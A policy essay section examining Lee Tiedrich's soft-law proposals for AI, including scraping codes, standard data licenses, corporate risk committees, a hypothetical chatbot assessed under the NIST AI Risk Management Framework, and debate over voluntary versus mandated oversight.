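Tiedrich's most developed proposal for soft law concerns data scraping, the automated copying of material from other people's websites. AI developers train large language models on enormous amounts of this material, often without asking or paying. In March 2024 she described the problem in *The AI data scraping challenge*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site. Scraping can violate copyright, privacy and contract terms, but it also supports useful work, such as research on opioid deaths. Lawsuits may eventually settle these disputes, though she noted that they are slow and too expensive for many injured people. She wanted policymakers and others to consider combining laws with codes of conduct, standard contract terms, technical tools and education.

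The contract part came from a Global Partnership on AI project that Tiedrich had worked on since its early stages. In *How can standard contract terms advance responsible AI data and model sharing*, written after workshops in Munich and Washington, she and Avdulla reported strong demand for ready-made terms but warned that they would probably not be "the sole solution."

She returned to contracts in January 2025 with three co-authors, in the OECD's *How might standard contract terms help unlock responsible AI data sharing?* Their research covered eight jurisdictions and drew on 15 interviews and a survey. They found that many data licenses are custom-written, which is hardest on small organizations that can't pay lawyers to review them. Their model is Creative Commons, whose free licenses let a photographer choose standard permissions instead of drafting them. They propose either a range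 of standard licenses to choose from or a fixed set of core terms with optional clauses, for example for medical data.

Some license terms are hard to draft. Many licenses allow only "non-commercial" use without defining the term, so a university may not know whether it can train a model with a corporate sponsor. Licenses often require credit to the source, but a model's answer may not reproduce any identifiable text from its training data. Some practitioners didn't want licenses to refer to ethical codes, because a code can change after the parties sign. Tiedrich usually counts adaptability as an advantage of soft law, but in a contract it can leave the parties unsure what they agreed to.

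In February 2025 the OECD published the fullest version, *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data* (2025). As a compromise among governments, it is weaker evidence of Tiedrich's own views than the 2024 article, but its main proposals are close to hers. The summary in the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property* adds details such as a registry to track who follows the code. Together, the documents suggest the following division of labor:

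| Tool | What it would do | What it would leave to courts and legislators |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Define terms, set separate guidelines for companies that collect data and companies that use it, and record who takes part | Whether scraping without permission is legal, and what to do about companies that stay out |
| Standard contract terms | Give owners and developers a ready-made license and reduce the cost of negotiating | Whether the developer needs a license at all |
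| Technical tools | Control access to a site, monitor contracts automatically and pay owners directly | Whether evading these controls is illegal, and the penalty |
| Public education | Teach owners how to protect their rights and developers what the law requires | Help for owners who know their rights but can't afford to sue |

For example, a small newspaper that wants payment for its archive could learn about its options from a public guide, pick a standard license and post the terms in a form that software can read. When the crawler of a developer that follows the code finds the terms, the developer either pays or leaves the archive alone, and nobody has to hire a lawyer.

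The arrangement works less well with a developer that thinks it is allowed to take the archive for free. A contract binds only those who agree to it, and the usual instructions to crawlers depend on trust. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes in its summary of the OECD report that stronger technical barriers can be expensive and hard to build without harming the website. The newspaper's bargaining power therefore depends heavily on copyright law, which differs between countries. The OECD's *Guidelines for Scraping or Collecting Publicly Accessible Data* explains that scraping may count as fair use in the United States, while the EU has specific exceptions for text and data mining and Japan permits scraping for computerized analysis.

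If American courts decide that fair use covers most AI training, developers will have little reason to buy licenses for material they can get from the open web. Standard licenses could become very common if the courts decide that it doesn't. Until then, the uncertainty gives developers and rights holders some reason to make deals. In a 2024 article, Tiedrich mentions OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and Shutterstock, and Google's with Reddit. Those deals are between large organizations, so they don't show that a small newspaper would get one. According to MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, no standard data license has been widely adopted.

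### Companies that refuse to sign

A voluntary code binds only the companies that sign it, and those that most need restraining may be the least willing to sign. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

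Companies that sign the EU code's copyright chapter promise to obey machine-readable instructions to crawlers and not to bypass technical barriers, much as Tiedrich's proposed scraping code might require. Meta and xAI both declined to sign that chapter. Tiedrich reported in 2024 that a working group convened by the British government to write an earlier copyright code couldn't reach agreement. To write such a code, copyright owners and AI companies have to agree on much of what they are litigating, and whichever side expects to win in court has little reason to compromise.

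Signatures don't guarantee good conduct either. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties for advanced AI depend on companies' own declarations. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to develop the ability to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office now has a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models, which should make false declarations riskier.

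Tiedrich would presumably reply first that soft law is fast. The EU's experience supports this more for codes than for standards. Experts finished the code of practice in less than a year, about two months late, while most of the standards requested in 2023 remain unfinished. The code was quicker partly because a small group drafted it and didn't need consensus among national standards bodies. That also means fewer people had a real say in it.

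Governments can also make voluntary practices binding once they have seen them work. Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, well before California's law made them mandatory for large developers. The OECD sees a similar role for its scraping proposals, which could meet immediate needs and help policymakers who later want to change the law. Legislators can take tested definitions from a code and learn which steps companies can carry out.

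This answers the objection only if a legislature has already acted or eventually does. If Meta refuses the EU code, it must still comply with the AI Act and show the AI Office by some other means that it meets the same duties. A developer that rejected an international code on scraping would face no such demand in a country whose courts allowed the practice. Tiedrich's combination therefore needs laws on scraping early, with at least a rule on when developers must ask permission and a penalty for evading technical controls. She includes laws in the combination but hasn't said what they should require.

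## Managing AI risk inside companies

Companies have to decide how to build and use AI before legislatures and standards bodies finish their work. Tiedrich's advice to companies is more detailed than most of her advice to governments. *10 Steps To Creating Trustworthy AI Applications* (Tiedrich and Qadir, 2020), written while she was at Covington, contains her fullest advice, with ten practices for companies that wanted to act while the policy debate continued.

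### Preparing for laws that don't exist yet

In her 2024 talk to the World Policy Conference, Tiedrich told companies to be ready to adapt because the law was certain to change. It did change, and by July 2026 American states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 of them, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

Tiedrich and Qadir recommended that companies follow pending proposals for AI laws, especially those that would materially affect their own AI. One of their examples was the European Commission's February 2020 suggestion that high-risk AI should pass an assessment before sale. The EU later adopted a version of this, so a company that took the advice had years to prepare. But preparing early can also waste money. A hiring-tool developer that rushed to meet the EU's original deadline could have waited another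 16 months.

Many existing laws also apply to companies. "To bring a lawsuit, you don't need a new AI law," Tiedrich says in the University of Maryland profile.

Her other main advice in the talk was to have engineers work with legal, ethics and policy staff throughout the AI lifecycle, from design through testing and use to retirement. Some legal problems are easier to fix during design than in a finished product. For example, if a lawyer points out early that the company may need to prove what its software told a customer, engineers can build in a log. If the lawyer first sees the product a week before launch, the company has to delay it or do without the log.

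The 2020 article proposes a committee of legal, business, technology and security experts to manage a company's AI and set procedures for decisions, documentation, training and audits. Its work would start with a risk assessment that considers both the industry and the particular use. For instance, software that schedules hospital appointments is used in a high-risk industry but usually poses little risk itself.

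Most of this is sensible, but Tiedrich and Qadir say companies "can" or "may want to" do much of it. They don't say whether the committee should be able to block a launch, which probably matters more than who sits on it.

### Boards and investors

Tiedrich and Qadir briefly advise directors and officers to consider how much oversight is appropriate, given their legal duties, how much AI the company uses and how risky that AI is. On that view, the board of a bank that uses AI to approve loans should watch it more closely than the board of a retailer that uses AI to write product descriptions. Tiedrich and Qadir set no minimum, so a board could consider the question and decide to do very little.

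A speaker in *AI In the Public Interest* (2026), a discussion of boardroom risks by the law firm WilmerHale, cited a McKinsey survey in which 66% of boards had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, and one in three said AI wasn't on their agenda. The speaker also said that shareholder proposals about AI at S&P 500 companies had more than quadrupled in a year.

In *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), an article for the OECD's AI policy site, Tiedrich argues that reliable testing would help organizations get more from their AI investments. Investors could therefore ask a company what it tested, under what conditions and who checked the results. They would learn more from the answers than from asking whether the company has a set of AI principles.

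### The NIST framework, applied to a chatbot

The best-known American guide to this kind of work is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST published in January 2023. In a July 2026 article, Tiedrich cites it as a leading framework that already includes testing throughout the AI lifecycle, and says the next step is to develop tests for different settings. She approves of that feature but doesn't assess the framework as a whole. She also held a post at NIST and co-taught a course at Maryland with a class session on the framework, but neither shows what she thinks of it.

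An earlier Covington blog post was more critical of NIST's work. Inside Global Tech's *AI Standards Update* (2020), published in August, called NIST's draft principles for explainable AI "an important step" but noted that they lacked detailed guidance for organizations. It compared them with the British data protection regulator's guidance, which covered practice in more detail. Tiedrich, Choi and Yoon (2021) published a journal version, *NIST Solicits Comments on Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Covington's online toolkit, *Artificial Intelligence*, links to a 2022 post on the draft risk framework and lists Tiedrich as a contact. But the firm kept updating the toolkit after she left, so its text is evidence of Covington's approach rather than hers.

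NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In a hypothetical example that doesn't come from Tiedrich, an online furniture retailer plans to answer customers' questions about deliveries and refunds with a chatbot built on another company's general-purpose model.

**Govern** covers the policies and responsibilities that support the other three functions. The retailer's chief executive makes the head of customer service responsible for the chatbot and appoints a committee that includes a lawyer, an engineer and a security specialist. The committee writes a policy on who can shut the chatbot down, what the model's supplier must disclose and when the board should hear about a problem.

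**Map** means working out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. The product manager does this with the lawyer and some of the staff who currently answer customers. They write down what the chatbot will do and list the risks. The chatbot might promise a refund the company doesn't owe, refuse one it does owe, or reveal one customer's address to another. They decide that it may explain the refund policy but can't issue refunds. The committee then sets a limit of five wrong answers per 1,000 refund questions and approves the project.

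**Measure** means testing and tracking those risks. The model's developer may have tested it for dangerous abilities, but not for mistakes about the retailer's refund policy. In her July 2026 article, Tiedrich says that developers and the companies that deploy their models may need different tests. Engineers, together with testers who didn't build the chatbot, ask it 1,000 refund questions and find 12 wrong answers. If customers ask 20,000 such questions a month, about 240 of the answers would be wrong at that rate. The testers also check whether the chatbot recognizes questions it can't answer reliably, which NIST's 2020 draft called "knowledge limits." They report the error rates and include examples of the failures.

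**Manage** means deciding what to do about the results. The head of customer service delays the launch while engineers make the chatbot quote the policy word for word and pass unusual cases to a person. A second test finds three errors per 1,000, so the chatbot goes live with a notice that it is AI, a way to reach a person and a procedure for complaints. A month later, staff check a sample of real conversations and find nine errors per 1,000, because customers ask messier questions than the testers did. The head of customer service switches off refund answers until the engineers fix the problem. This function produces a launch decision, a response plan and a record of incidents, which the committee uses when it revises the policy.

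The drop in performance after launch is an example of what Tiedrich calls the "AI evaluation gap." Citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, she explains that tests often fail to predict how AI will perform in the real world. The chatbot would need further testing if the retailer let it issue refunds itself, because AI agents, which can act on their own, create new problems for evaluators.

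NIST lets each organization decide how much risk is acceptable. Another retailer could set its limit at 20 errors per 1,000, launch the first version and still say that it followed the framework. A retailer that looks only at its own losses would also manage some types of error much better than others. It has a reason to fix a chatbot that promises too much, because it may have to pay. But when the chatbot wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money and the retailer may save some.

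### What the White House wants removed

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI Risk Management Framework. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress.

NIST has meanwhile worked on more specialized guidance. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft profile on AI and cybersecurity, which the National Law Review describes as a guide for organizations adopting AI tools. In August 2026 it published a draft four-stage method for organizations to design their own AI evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The comment period ended on October 6. The method is close to what Tiedrich asked for in July, which was tests that balance standardization with customization. For the furniture retailer,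 it may be more useful than a revised framework, because designing good test questions is the hard part of evaluation.

The deletions would remove some ideas Tiedrich has supported. In 2020 she and Qadir suggested diversity and inclusion in the AI workforce as one way to make systems fairer. In 2024 she called for better measurement of AI's benefits and environmental impacts. She didn't mention the instruction to NIST when she described the Action Plan to The Regulatory Review in February 2026.

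A company can still test for bias and measure its energy use whatever the framework contains, and discrimination law will still apply. The deletions could matter more to an employee who wants funding for that work and can no longer cite NIST's text to get it. They also show that soft law is easy to change for political as well as technical reasons.

### When safety doesn't pay

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke, doubts that companies will police themselves. *Duke Faculty Join Federal Roundtable Focused on AI* (Kingery, 2024) reports that other participants described how they teach ethics to their students. Rudin teaches it too, but said it wouldn't stop the problem. She argued that companies fire their ethics groups because "it's specifically not in their financial interests to be ethical," and concluded that the government needs to regulate, starting with matters such as access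 to biometric data.

Tiedrich and Qadir write that malfunctioning AI can lead to lawsuits and damage a company's reputation. These risks give companies a reason to prevent harm when the injured people are customers who can leave or sue. That incentive is much weaker in Rudin's example of risk scores in criminal justice. Defendants can lose their freedom partly because of a score from a model they can't inspect, and they can't switch to another supplier. The company selling the model has to satisfy the courts and agencies that use it, which may not notice its mistakes.

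Even companies that take safety seriously can fail to manage risk. Large AI developers had published safety frameworks well before the failed experiments of summer 2026. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments went wrong. They blame inadequate procedures for development and testing, which internal governance should get right.

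Tiedrich's position is partly consistent with Rudin's objection. Tiedrich sees a role for hard law, and both women value public testing. Rudin praised NIST's facial recognition tests and asked for similar ones in health care, where she couldn't compare her own irregular-heartbeat detector with the Apple Watch. Tiedrich likewise argues that standardized evaluations could help new companies enter the market.

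But Tiedrich also told The Regulatory Review that companies can "lead through self-regulation" while policy develops, and Rudin's objection applies most strongly to this claim. None of the ten steps would prevent a new chief executive from dissolving the AI committee to save money. The outside testing that Tiedrich describes in her July article has a similar weakness, because the US government's testing arrangements with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI are voluntary.

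The law could keep the committee in place by requiring its work. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules about what each system may do. They prefer management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and monitor the results. The company has some freedom to choose its methods, as a dog on a leash has some freedom to explore, but a person must provide continuing oversight.

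In the chatbot example, such a law would require the retailer to choose its own limit, such as five errors per 1,000, justify it, test against it and keep records that a regulator could inspect. The retailer could no longer skip the work or quietly abandon it, though it could still pick a weak limit or write a plan that nobody follows. The regulator would therefore need enough expertise to challenge weak plans and the power to punish companies that don't follow their plans. Illinois's audit requirement adds an outside check for the largest AI developers.

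This approach fits Tiedrich's position better than Rudin's objection does. She starts from much the same premises, and her ten steps could supply much of what such a law would require. She goes beyond a leash in approving of the EU's bans, which are fixed rules about what companies may not do. The larger difference is that Coglianese and Crum want the law to make companies manage their risks, while Tiedrich accepts in her July article that evaluations could be voluntary in some countries and mandatory in others. A voluntary approach may be good enough for the retailer's chatbot, because the losses are small and customers can complain. It is much harder to defend for software that scores defendants, or for experiments on unreleased models that can attack other people's computers.
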